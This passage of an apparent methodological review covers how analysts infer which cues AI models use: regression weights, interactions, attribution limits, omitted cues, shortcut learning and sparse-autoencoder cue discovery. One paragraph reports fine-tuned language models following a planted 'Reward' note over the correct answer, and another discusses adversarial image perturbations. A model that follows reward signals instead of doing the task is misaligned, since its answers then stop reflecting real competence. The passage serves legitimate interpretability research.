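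Suppressors also affect nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, built a task whose answer depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Noise contaminates the measurements of both signals, and a third cue records only the noise. Three common methods, which approximate the model near one case with a linear formula, assigned considerable importance to the noise cue. Gjølbye and colleagues' correction, PatternLocal, reduced this to almost zero by relating each cue to the local formula's output across similar cases in the training data. PatternLocal needs enough similar cases to work and, like the activation pattern, is unsuitable for finding every cue a model uses.

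The clearest examples of suppressors show that a near-zero validity is not a good reason to leave a cue off the list. These examples come from constructed data, so we can't infer from them how often language models use suppressors.

### Networks with equal accuracy and different cues

Correlated cues also affect what a network learns. If two cues predict the labels equally well in the training data, the data alone can't determine which one the network will use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce networks that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

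In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property, so the two cues correlated perfectly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

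Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses that were not properly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as a counting rule would, and others rejected most of them, as a nesting rule would. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

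A few single-layer networks instead accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for the familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Even an unlimited number of familiar strings would not have revealed how these networks would treat the new ones.

Language models can also learn to use two perfectly correlated cues. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. A note reading "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option, and "Reward: 0" beside the others. Without the notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so they would appear to have learned the task on an ordinary test. But when Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100%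 of the time. Models fine-tuned without the notes did so only 12% to 16% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" during training made little difference.

The notes' influence depended on how reliable they had been in training. In a science test with Qwen3, models trained with notes that were always right followed misleading notes 95% of the time. Models trained with notes that were right half the time followed misleading notes only 5% of the time, although notes that are right half the time are still far better than guessing. A cue's validity in the training data is therefore a poor guide to its weight in the trained model, because the model may have a better cue available.

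Networks can come to use different cues without any planted shortcut. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices. On images of clothing, for example, accuracy averaged about 93%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. They used four explanation methods to compare which inputs mattered most to networks that had given the same answer. On tabular data, the networks' top-ranked inputs generally overlapped least when the starting weights differed. Differences in the order of the training data or in *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, usually had less effect.

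Apicella and colleagues caution that different rankings don't prove different mechanisms, and correlated inputs are one reason. One of their datasets describes each spoken letter by 617 acoustic features. Two networks could respond to the same sound through neighboring features and have no top-ranked feature in common, just as the word-count and sentence-count models have a cosine of zero. The parenthesis and reward experiments are stronger evidence of different mechanisms because the researchers changed the inputs and the models' answers diverged.

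### Getting more reliable weights

The most direct remedy for correlated cues is to use a sample in which they vary separately. If word and sentence counts are normally distributed and correlate at .95, only about 16 reviews in 10,000 have standardized counts that differ by more than 1. Each of these is as useful as about twelve ordinary reviews for finding out which count a model uses. Computing the counts takes very little time, so a researcher could search a million reviews and test the model on the roughly 1,600 that qualify. Selecting reviews by their cue values does not bias the weights if the model's rule is linear, but it makes the sample less representative, so the researcher should estimate achievement and G from a natural sample.

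Several natural samples can serve the same purpose if their correlations differ. If the rule is linear and the analyst has included every cue and measured each one well, the raw weights should be the same in every sample, apart from sampling error. If they change, the analyst has probably missed a cue or a nonlinear response. Changing samples can also reveal rules that worked in only one of them. After Laubrock fine-tuned the model on correctly labeled news, its judgments of chat messages were worse than chance.

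However, collections from different places may contain the same correlations. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined the common practice of testing question-answering models on other datasets for the same task. Different datasets had the same types of shortcuts, so a model could score well on a new dataset by using the same bad rule. Before treating a second collection as an independent test, a researcher should check that the correlation in question is weaker there.

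Confidence intervals show when the data can't separate two cues. They should be reported for the difference between the two weights as well as for each weight, because the errors in the two estimates are correlated. In the example with 400 reviews, the word-count model's weights differ by .80, and the standard error of that difference is about .19, twice that of either weight. The data would still distinguish the cues with 400 reviews, but often would not with 50.

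Intervals from one network describe only that network. This is enough for an audit of a finished model, whose parameters are fixed. A claim that a training method makes models rely on certain cues also needs several training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this argument for accuracy comparisons in medical imaging. It adds the variation between random seeds to the uncertainty and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to call one model better. Including this variation also makes sense for cue weights. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a more demanding option, a measure by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici of how much a cue's importance varies across a whole class of models. If a cue is important in some of the accurate models and irrelevant in others, its weight in one model is weak evidence of its weight in the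 rest.

If nothing separates the cues, the analyst can treat them as a group. In the example with 400 reviews, the combined weight of word and sentence count has a standard error of only .03, so the analyst can tell that the model's ratings rise with length, but not whether word count or sentence count matters. That is often enough if the two counts will keep rising and falling together, but not if someone can change one without the other, for example by splitting long sentences to get a better rating.

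## Nonlinear rules, interactions and the meaning of the residual

Regression weights can mislead even if the cues are uncorrelated and perfectly measured, because least squares returns weights whether or not the model's rule is linear. These weights define the weighted sum that comes closest, on average, to the model's answers in that sample. For yes-or-no cues, this sum is the best *additive* approximation, meaning the best formula in which each cue contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other cues. For numerical cues, a straight-line fit is more restrictive than an additive formula, which could also let each cue's contribution follow a curve.

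### Two rules for two cues

Suppose two yes-or-no cues are independent and each occurs in half of the reviews. One model flags a review if exactly one of the cues is present. The cues might be a high star rating and praise in the text, so that the model flags reviews whose stars and text disagree. Another model answers "genuine" only if a review mentions both the street and the bathroom. With 1 for "present", "flagged" and "genuine", the answers and the best linear predictions are:

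| First cue | Second cue | "Exactly one" rule | Linear prediction | "Both" rule | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | .50 | 0 | −.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | .50 | 0 | .25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | .50 | 0 | .25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | .50 | 1 | .75 |

The first model flags half of the reviews with high ratings and half of those with low ratings, so its answers don't correlate with the rating. They don't correlate with praise either, for the same reason. Both weights and R_s are therefore zero, and would stay zero with more reviews, although changing either cue alone would change every answer.

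The second model's rule is a pure interaction, the product of the two cues, so neither cue has any effect without the other. Each cue still has a weight of .5. The residuals have a variance of 1/16 and the answers a variance of 3/16, so R_s² is 2/3 and R_s is .82, slightly above the average for people. From these figures, an analyst would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model adds the two cues.

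A rule that outputs 1 when cues a and b are both present, and 0 otherwise, is a pure interaction, ab, if each cue is coded 1 for present and 0 for absent. If absent is coded −1 instead, the same rule becomes ¼ + ¼a + ¼b + ¼ab, which has two separate effects and an interaction. Statisticians usually credit the separate effects with all the variance they can explain and count only the rest as interaction. If the cues are independent and each is present half the time, the separate effects get two thirds of the variance and the interaction gets one third. Both formulas produce the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers which is closer to the network's computation.

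The fit also depends on how common the cues are. If each cue occurs in a share p of the reviews, R_s for the "both" rule is √(2p / (1 + p)), which is .43 when p is .1 and .97 when p is .9. For the "exactly one" rule, R_s is .88 at both values of p, but the weights change sign, from .8 each when p is .1 to −.8 each when p is .9. Praise would therefore seem to make the model more likely to judge a review suspicious when the cues are rare and less likely when they are common, although the rule is the same.

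### Why linear formulas fit so well

Psychologists argued for decades about what a good linear fit reveals. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that even a formula that predicts a judge's answers perfectly doesn't reveal the mental process behind them. When X and Y are positive, for example, √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equals X + Y, so no set of answers could show which of the two a judge computes. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. A regression can't identify a judge's mental process from correct predictions, just as the chemical formula can't identify the crystal structure.

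Hoffman also described a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist claimed to look for patterns, considering some scores in pairs and paying most attention to extreme values. A formula built from this account correlated at .88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a linear formula reached .91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the complex formula replaced four of the scores with two products and so lost information that the linear one kept. Adding the products to all eight scores would have been a better test.

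In 1961, Yntema and Torgerson gave a mathematical reason to expect good linear fits. Their example consisted entirely of products of pairs of cues, yet an additive formula accounted for 94% of the variance. It fit well because each cue always pushed the result in the same direction, and a straight line captures much of any such relationship. The fit worsens, however, as more cues are multiplied together. If a judge multiplies independent cues that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear formula correlates with the judgments at .93 for two cues, .85 for three, .66 for six and .49 for nine.

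Dawes and Corrigan extended the argument in 1974. According to *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), they noted that researchers had mostly applied linear models where, for each cue, the outcome consistently rose or fell as the cue increased, and where the measurements contained error. Linear models fit well under these conditions even if their weights aren't the best ones. The linearity researchers had found in human judges might therefore be a property of the method.

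### What a high correlation can hide

Some researchers tried to settle the matter by fitting rival formulas and choosing the one with the higher correlation. Einhorn found that a multiplicative formula beat a linear one for 32 of 37 people who ranked jobs. Goldberg found that the linear formula did better for all 29 clinicians who tried to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, used two invented datasets to show that the wrong formula can have the higher correlation, even when the data contain no error.

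In Birnbaum's first dataset, a clinician rates neuroticism from two test scores. Each additional point on the first test raises the rating by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the second score, so the rule is multiplicative. The standard multiplicative formula nevertheless had a lower correlation (.899) than the linear one (.930), because it assumes that the effects vanish at a score of zero, and in this dataset they vanish elsewhere. In the second dataset, each doubling of either cue adds one point to a job's attractiveness, so the rule is additive. Yet the multiplicative formula had the higher correlation, .998 against .933, because it uses logarithms, which match the doubling.

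Birnbaum recommended plotting the judgments against one cue, with a separate curve for each level of the other. If the cues have additive effects, the curves are parallel. Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, applied this test to five real experiments in which the curves were not parallel. Additive formulas still had correlations of .964 to .9997 with the judgments. In one experiment, people judged the average grayness of two chips, and the distance between the highest and lowest curves varied by more than two to one, yet the correlation was .983. Anderson argued that any plausible formula predicts low responses to low stimuli and high responses to high ones, which is enough for a high correlation. Anderson and Shanteau criticized the same practice in a 1977 paper titled "Weak inference with linear models".

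Testing whether cues interact requires cases that systematically combine the cues' levels, and natural samples rarely contain all the combinations. Birnbaum objected that representative designs can make a seriously wrong formula look good and leave no way to detect the error. For AI models, an analyst can add constructed reviews to a natural sample to test for interactions.

The response scale can make curves nonparallel even when the judge combines cues linearly. Anderson traced one of the five failures to the scale of grayness rather than to the way people combined the chips. The same ambiguity arises with language models. Suppose a model's log-odds are −4 without either of two cues and each cue adds 2. The rule is additive in log-odds, but in probabilities the first cue adds .10 when the second is absent and .38 when it is present, which looks like an interaction.

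One-word answers distort the scale even more. If the log-odds start at −3 and each cue adds 2, the model favors "genuine" only when both cues are present. An analyst who had only the answers would find the "both" rule and an R_s of .82, although the log-odds would give an R_s of 1. No such change of scale could explain the "exactly one" rule, because under that rule each cue raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present.

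### Separating randomness from misfit

Repeated judgments of the same cases show how much of a person's 1 − R_s² is inconsistency. If each judgment is the sum of a stable part and independent random error, the correlation between two sessions equals the stable part's share of the variance. The remaining variance is random error. The stable share minus R_s² is *misfit*, which comes from nonlinearity, missing cues or errors in coding the cues.

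Hoffman had people judge the same profiles again after several days. One judge of intelligence had an R_s of .829 and a correlation between sessions of .836. Linear use of the nine cues therefore accounts for about 69% of the variance in that judge's ratings, misfit of the linear model for 15% and inconsistency for 16%. Another judge had an R_s of .948 and a correlation between sessions of .876, which leaves no variance to attribute to misfit. Without the second session, an analyst might have attributed both judges' residuals to the same cause.

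A network that always returns the same log-odds for a review has no inconsistency, so its whole residual is misfit. If the researcher instead records words sampled from the network's output probabilities, its answers vary randomly. Suppose the probability of "genuine" is .7 for half of the reviews and .3 for the other half. Two answers to the same review then correlate at only .16 across the sample, and R_s for single answers can't exceed .40, even if a linear formula reproduces the probabilities exactly. Averaging 20 answers per review raises this limit to .89, and recording the log-odds removes the sampling noise. If a model writes out its reasoning first, though, even the final log-odds can differ between runs, because the reasoning differs.

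Always taking the more probable word also makes the answers repeatable but doesn't make the rule linear. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, note that language models are often more consistent annotators than people and suggest that the models have more stable internal representations of cues and weights. Consistency is weak evidence for this, since a network that followed the "exactly one" rule would also give the same answers every time.

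Fitting more flexible formulas to held-out cases can divide the misfit further. The invented figures below are for a model whose log-odds vary slightly between runs:

| Measure | Share of variance | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | .50 | – |
| Additive formula with curves | .56 | .06 |
| Formula with curves and interactions | .68 | .12 |
| Correlation between two runs | .95 | .27 |

Here curves account for 6% of the variance, interactions for another 12% and randomness for 5%. The remaining 27% comes from unlisted cues, coding errors or interactions that the flexible formula failed to learn. An analyst who had only the R_s² of .50 could not have separated these sources. Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure how the answers change with the wording of the instructions. To measure that, an analyst has to vary the wording too.

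### When the residual contains skill

Random error can't produce a positive C on average, because it doesn't correlate with anything, but it does bring C closer to zero. If half of a person's residual variance is noise, C can't exceed .71, however accurate the other half is. A deterministic network has no such limit, so the same skill outside the linear formula produces a higher C.

Suppose the criterion follows the "both" rule and a network has learned it exactly. R_e and R_s are both .82, and G and C are both 1. The linear term of the lens model equation contributes .67 and the residual term .33, so achievement is 1. A linear copy of the network, made by bootstrapping, would have an achievement of only .82. With the "exactly one" rule, the network would still be perfect, but the copy would be useless because it would give every review the same score.

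More generally, if G and R_e are positive, a judge is more accurate than its linear copy when

C > (G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²)) · √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s))

With Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for people, the right side is about .35, far above the average C, which is why a linear copy tends to predict better than the person it copies. The same may not be true of networks, because their residuals can consist entirely of learned responses. But those responses may be mistakes. If guests' satisfaction rises steadily with the warmth of their reviews but a network ignores warmth above a certain level, its linear copy could predict satisfaction better than the network does.

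As with people, a positive C can come from a shared nonlinear rule or a missing cue. To test for a suspected interaction between two cues, the analyst can add their product to both regressions. If the interaction was responsible, C falls and the linear term rises by a similar amount. This shows only that the interaction is valid in the sample, and it could still be an accident of data collection, like the curly apostrophes.

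People's residuals aren't entirely noise either. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzed clinicians' ratings of personality test profiles, which the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Formulas that included the spread of scores within a profile fitted the ratings better than the linear formula did. Another paper with the same main title, *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment*, estimates the nonlinearity that a community of judges shares. A similar analysis could check whether different language models depart from their linear formulas on the same reviews. If they do, the cause is more likely to be a shared interaction or a missing cue than the peculiarities of each model.

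### Weights that change from case to case

Many simple networks are linear within limited regions of their input. They alternate weighted sums with *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that change only when a unit switches between these two states.

A network with two such units can compute the "exactly one" rule. One unit receives x₁ − x₂, the other receives x₂ − x₁, and the network adds their outputs. When x₁ is larger, only the first unit is active, and the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1. When x₂ is larger, only the second is active, and the weights are −1 and 1. These opposite weights cancel in the balanced sample, so the regression gave both cues a weight of zero.

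Many language models use smooth units instead of ReLU, and their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the weights they give their inputs can change gradually. Those inputs are also numerical codes for pieces of words, not an analyst's cues. A cue's effect can still differ from review to review. In the earlier model, exclamation marks count in favor of angry reviews and against enthusiastic ones. If each mark shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction, 80% of the reviews are enthusiastic and punctuation varies equally in both groups, the regression weight is −.6, which isn't the effect in any review. Fitting the two groups separately would recover both effects, but the analyst would do that only if they suspected that tone mattered.

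People's weights change with context too. Birnbaum (1976), in *Intuitive numerical prediction*, trained people to predict a number from each of two cues separately, then gave them one cue or both. A cue had less effect when the other was also available, and less still when the other was more valid. This suggests that people average cues. If one cue predicts 90 and another predicts 70, averaging them equally gives 80, so the second cue lowers the estimate even if 70 is a high score. In a sample where both cues are always present, averaging is the same as adding with fixed weights of .5, and a linear formula fits perfectly. An analyst can tell averaging from adding only by including cases that lack one of the cues. Natural reviews omit many details, so analysts can use them for this if they code missing details as missing rather than as average values.

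Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, concluded that weights are only as good as the model that produced them, and that analysts should expect weights to change with the task and the context. Shanteau singled out Anderson's information integration theory because its researchers tested the form of the rule before they estimated any weights. Studies that capture the weights of AI models could also test the form of the rule first.

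### Local linear formulas and additive models

When the weights change from case to case, an analyst can fit a separate linear formula around each case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this for any model whose outputs the analyst can record. For a written review, LIME creates many variants by deleting random words and obtains the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to these outputs, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The formula's weights describe how the words affect the model's output for that review.

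LIME's weights depend on how quickly this importance declines. Suppose a review mentions both the street and the bathroom, and the model follows the "both" rule. If all four combinations of keeping and deleting the two mentions count equally, LIME gives each mention a weight of .5. If each deletion cuts a variant's importance to a quarter, each weight is .8, and the weights approach 1 as the neighborhood shrinks. For the same review under the "exactly one" rule, the corresponding weights are 0, −.6 and nearly −1. A wide neighborhood therefore brings back the problem that the local formula was meant to solve.

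LIME can also miss an interaction because it only deletes words. If a review mentions the street but not the bathroom, deleting the mention of the street doesn't change the second model's answer, so the street gets a weight of zero. That weight is correct for that review, but an analyst who looked only at such reviews would never learn that the street matters when the review also mentions the bathroom.

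Another response is to keep one formula for all cases but make it more flexible. A *generalized additive model* gives each numerical cue its own curve, and some versions add a surface for each pair of cues. An analyst can see, for example, that an AI model's suspicion ratings rise with length up to 200 words and fall afterwards. But Laubrock's 34 text properties form 561 pairs, far too many to estimate reliably from 300 chat messages without strong restrictions. Pairwise surfaces can also miss rules that involve three or more cues.

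Even a formula with interactions doesn't directly show why two cues predict better together than separately. In the "exactly one" example, each cue alone explains none of the variance and the two together explain all of it, because they interact. In the earlier example of warmth and exclamation marks, the cues didn't interact, and the gain came from their correlation. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) distinguishes these causes. It first divides the prediction formula into separate effects and pure interactions, then divides the predictive power of two groups of cues into what each contributes alone, what their interactions add and what their statistical dependence adds or removes. A measure of only the total can miss both effects, because a gain from an interaction can cancel a loss from overlap.

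### The limits of one number per cue

Attribution methods such as SHAP summarize each cue's contribution to a single answer as one number. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves how little one can infer from these numbers when the method is complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and a baseline, such as the model's average output. It is *linear* if the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

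Two models can have the same attribution for a cue even if a change in that cue would move their scores in opposite directions. Suppose two models judge reviews only by length. Both give a 200-word review a score of .6 and have an average score of .4, so any complete method with the average as its baseline attributes .2 to length. But near 200 words, one model's score rises with each extra word and the other's falls. A writer who wanted a higher score would have to lengthen the review for the first model and shorten it for the second, and couldn't work out which to do from the attribution alone.

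The theorem generalizes this example. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, then for any way the output might respond to a cue near the case in question, and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. A test that uses only the attribution to decide whether raising the cue would raise the output can therefore do no better than random guessing.

The theorem limits what an attribution can guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong for trained networks. For a linear model, the slope and the average determine the attribution, so an analyst who knows the model is linear can recover the slope from the attribution and the average. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest the direct alternative of evaluating the model repeatedly on the inputs that matter for the question. In the example, the writer could submit versions of 190 and 210 words. The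 theorem doesn't apply directly to LIME, because LIME's weights don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline, but LIME has the problem of choosing a neighborhood instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complex functions with many bends. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions also fail for very simple functions with only one group of related cues, but it also proves a positive result for attributions to groups. In the "exactly one" example, a single score for the combination of star rating and praise can describe the rule, although no pair of separate numbers can. The paper applies this idea in a network that learns which inputs to group and adds up the groups' contributions.

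Grouping works best when the groups are small. A single group containing every cue could account for any answer exactly, but an analyst couldn't learn from it which cues the model used. A score for the combination of rating and praise also doesn't show that the model flags disagreement between them. To check this, the analyst needs the model's outputs for all four combinations of rating and praise.

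## Cues missing from the analyst's list

A formula, however flexible, can contain only the cues the analyst has listed. The lens model assumes that the analyst and the judge share one short list of cues. Many laboratory studies ensured this by giving each judge only a table of cue values. A network that judges natural cases receives much more. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A language model may receive thousands of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

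Even a 25-word chat message has far more properties than the 34 on Laubrock's list. Some of the AI messages had also been revised using students' comments about what still sounded artificial. This revision probably weakened the cues that people can name, which are also the cues most likely to be on a list.

### How an omitted cue changes the weights

Suppose a model's judgments follow Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + e, where both cues are standardized and e is uncorrelated with them. The analyst has listed x₂ but not x₁. In a regression on one standardized cue, the weight is the covariance of that cue with the judgments:

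b₂ = cov(x₂, Y) = β₁cov(x₂, x₁) + β₂var(x₂) + cov(x₂, e)

The covariance of two standardized cues is their correlation, r₁₂. The variance of x₂ is 1 and the last term is zero, so

b₂ = β₂ + β₁r₁₂

The term β₁r₁₂ is the *omitted-cue bias*, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. If a model uses only an unlisted cue (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0) that correlates at .6 with a listed one, the listed cue receives a weight of .6. Likewise, landmarks would get a weight of .32 for the earlier model whose judgments depended only on curly apostrophes. More data doesn't remove the bias. With 10,000 reviews, the 95% interval for the listed cue's weight in the first example would run from about .58 to .62, even though the model doesn't use that cue.

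The bias can also hide a cue that the model uses. If β₁ is .5, β₂ is −.3 and the correlation is again .6, the two terms cancel and the listed cue gets a weight of zero.

If the list has several cues, the bias in each cue's weight is β₁ times the weight that cue would get in a regression predicting the unlisted cue from the whole list. Adding a cue to the list can therefore increase the bias in another cue's weight. Suppose, in the earlier example of warmth and exclamation marks, that the model responds only to an unlisted cue that perfectly tracks the guest's satisfaction. Warmth would get a weight of .71 if it were the only cue listed and 1.41 once the analyst added exclamation marks, although the model uses neither.

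The regression for the criterion has the same bias if the unlisted cue is valid. If the criterion and the judgments both depended only on the unlisted cue, the two sets of weights would be proportional and G would be 1. An analyst would conclude that the model weights the listed cues correctly, although it ignores them all.

### Why listing everything fails

If an analyst with 1,000 images tried to avoid the bias by listing everything the network receives, the regression would have about 150 times as many weights as cases. It would fit perfectly whatever the network did, as with 99 cues and 100 reviews, but here infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well.

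The weight of a single pixel would mean very little, even though a network can judge millions of images and an analyst could collect enough judgments to get a unique solution. The same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in another, and a slight movement of the camera shifts the whole scene to different pixels. Tokens are more meaningful, but "not" has opposite implications in "not clean" and "not expensive". The cues that people can discuss, such as warmth or sharpness, are patterns across many pixels or tokens, and a person or an algorithm has to find those patterns before the analyst can estimate their weights.

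### Unlisted cues in images

Many early examples of networks using unintended cues came from medical imaging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several. Networks that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays relied on signs of where the image was taken, on chest drains, or on the markers that distinguish left from right. Others relied on the maker of an MRI scanner or on surgeons' ink marks on skin. A chest drain is part of a patient's treatment, so it can predict the disease in a hospital's archive but is useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

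Such marks remain easy to recover from recent networks. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 networks that turn images of blood cells into lists of numbers. A simple classifier using these numbers was 99.0% to 100% accurate at identifying which of four scanners had produced an image, and 78.2% to 97.1% accurate at identifying the cell's type, which is the medically useful property. The scanner was still identifiable among cells of a single type, so the result wasn't due to the scanners having photographed different types of cell.

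These results show that the cue is available to a diagnostic system, which may not use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and describes an experiment by Zhang that removed much of the information about the hospital from a pathology network's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from .948 to .579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from .982 to .961. The cue may not even come from training, since *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain scan can be decoded from networks that have not been pretrained.

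An analyst who thinks of the scanner can add it to the list, but a pattern that people can't see is harder to add. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image collections contain such patterns and that networks learn them. Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they changed each training photograph almost imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like unchanged photographs with wrong labels.

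In one version, all photographs of a class received the same wrong label. For example, every dog might be labeled a cat, so everything a person could see in the photographs was paired with the wrong label. A new network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, the figure was 63.3%. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In Brunswik's vocabulary, these patterns are valid cues, and no analyst could have listed them by looking at the pictures.

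Later papers have qualified this result. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are closely connected to visible ones, while others are accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes tiny changes that flip a network's answer but involve no predictive pattern, and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's parameters. A flipped answer is therefore weak evidence that the network has found a valid cue, but the success of the networks trained on mislabeled photographs is strong evidence.

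### Turning learned features into cues

Researchers can also search the data for cues. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this for text. They first convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model produces to summarize it, and train a *sparse autoencoder* on the embeddings. This small network learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features out of a large set, and the features often correspond to recognizable ideas. Next, a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero selects the features that best predict an outcome. Finally, GPT-4o compares texts that activate a selected feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

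The description is the new cue, so it has to be tested separately from the feature. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads held-out texts and marks whether each fits the description, and a regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome. Across news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 discovered cues were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, compared with at most 24 for three rival methods. For the speeches, adding 33 discovered cues to a well-known list of partisan phrases raised the AUC for predicting the speaker's party from .61 to .74.

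Movva and colleagues also prove how much predictive power a poor description can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a cue. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

Here δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts the description does not fit, share of texts without the feature), where precision and recall are the description's. Suppose that texts with a feature have an average outcome .30 higher than texts without it, and that the feature and its description each apply to 10% of texts. If precision and recall are both .9, δ is .11, so texts that fit the description must have an average outcome at least .19 higher than the rest. If both are .6, δ is .44, which is more than .30, so no difference is guaranteed.

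Movva and colleagues predicted clicks, ratings and party membership. An analyst who wants to know what an AI model responds to would have to predict the model's answers instead. This would identify the cues that the model tracks. Predicting the criterion identifies valid cues, as when *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for signs of AI-written text. Comparing the two sets could reveal valid cues that the model neglects, even if nobody had thought of them beforehand.

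The search can still miss cues. When Movva and colleagues planted five known topics as the answer, the method recovered two exactly and described the other three too broadly or too narrowly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders learn different features in different training runs on the same data. An analyst should therefore repeat the search several times.

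An embedding may also drop small details, such as the shape of an apostrophe, although features can sometimes pick them up. One difference that *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found between responses by GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 235B was the presence of malformed special characters, which few analysts would have listed as a stylistic cue.

A discovered cue can also stand in for something else. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of speeches about national parks, which predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states. To correct for this, they compare texts within groups, such as speeches on the same topic, and give rare groups more weight. In tests where the true cues were known, this raised the average agreement between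 discovered and true cues from .23 to .53 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the relevant topics were rarest.

Comparing within groups fails if a cue has opposite effects in different groups, as exclamation marks do in angry and enthusiastic reviews. Xu and colleagues handle this by adding the product of each feature and the grouping variable to the regression, but the researcher has to specify the groups in advance. Finding cues this way therefore still depends on a list, though a shorter one.

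### Generating contrasting images

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) let people name the cues in images. They trained a network to predict judges' decisions to jail defendants before trial from the defendants' mug shots. To find out which features the network used, they gradually altered an artificial face with an image generator to raise its predicted chance of detention, for example from 13% to 41%. The first and last faces are similar and differ mainly in the features that affect the network's prediction.

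Ludwig and Mullainathan showed 54 people pairs of generated faces and asked which face had the higher predicted risk, telling them the right answer each time. Accuracy rose from near chance to 67% after 30 pairs, but stayed around 51% with pairs of real mug shots, which differ in many irrelevant ways. Nearly 40% of the participants then said that the faces differed in how well-groomed they were. Ludwig and Mullainathan next trained another network on defendants matched for grooming and generated new pairs. This time, the most common answer was that the faces differed in fullness.

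A separate group of 343 people rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming, to test whether the earlier participants had read their own ideas into the images. These ratings explained 2.5% of the variance in the network's predictions. This is probably too low, because two people's ratings of the same face correlated at only .14. With about 11 ratings per face, the average rating would have a reliability of roughly .64, and correcting for this raises the share to about 3.9%.

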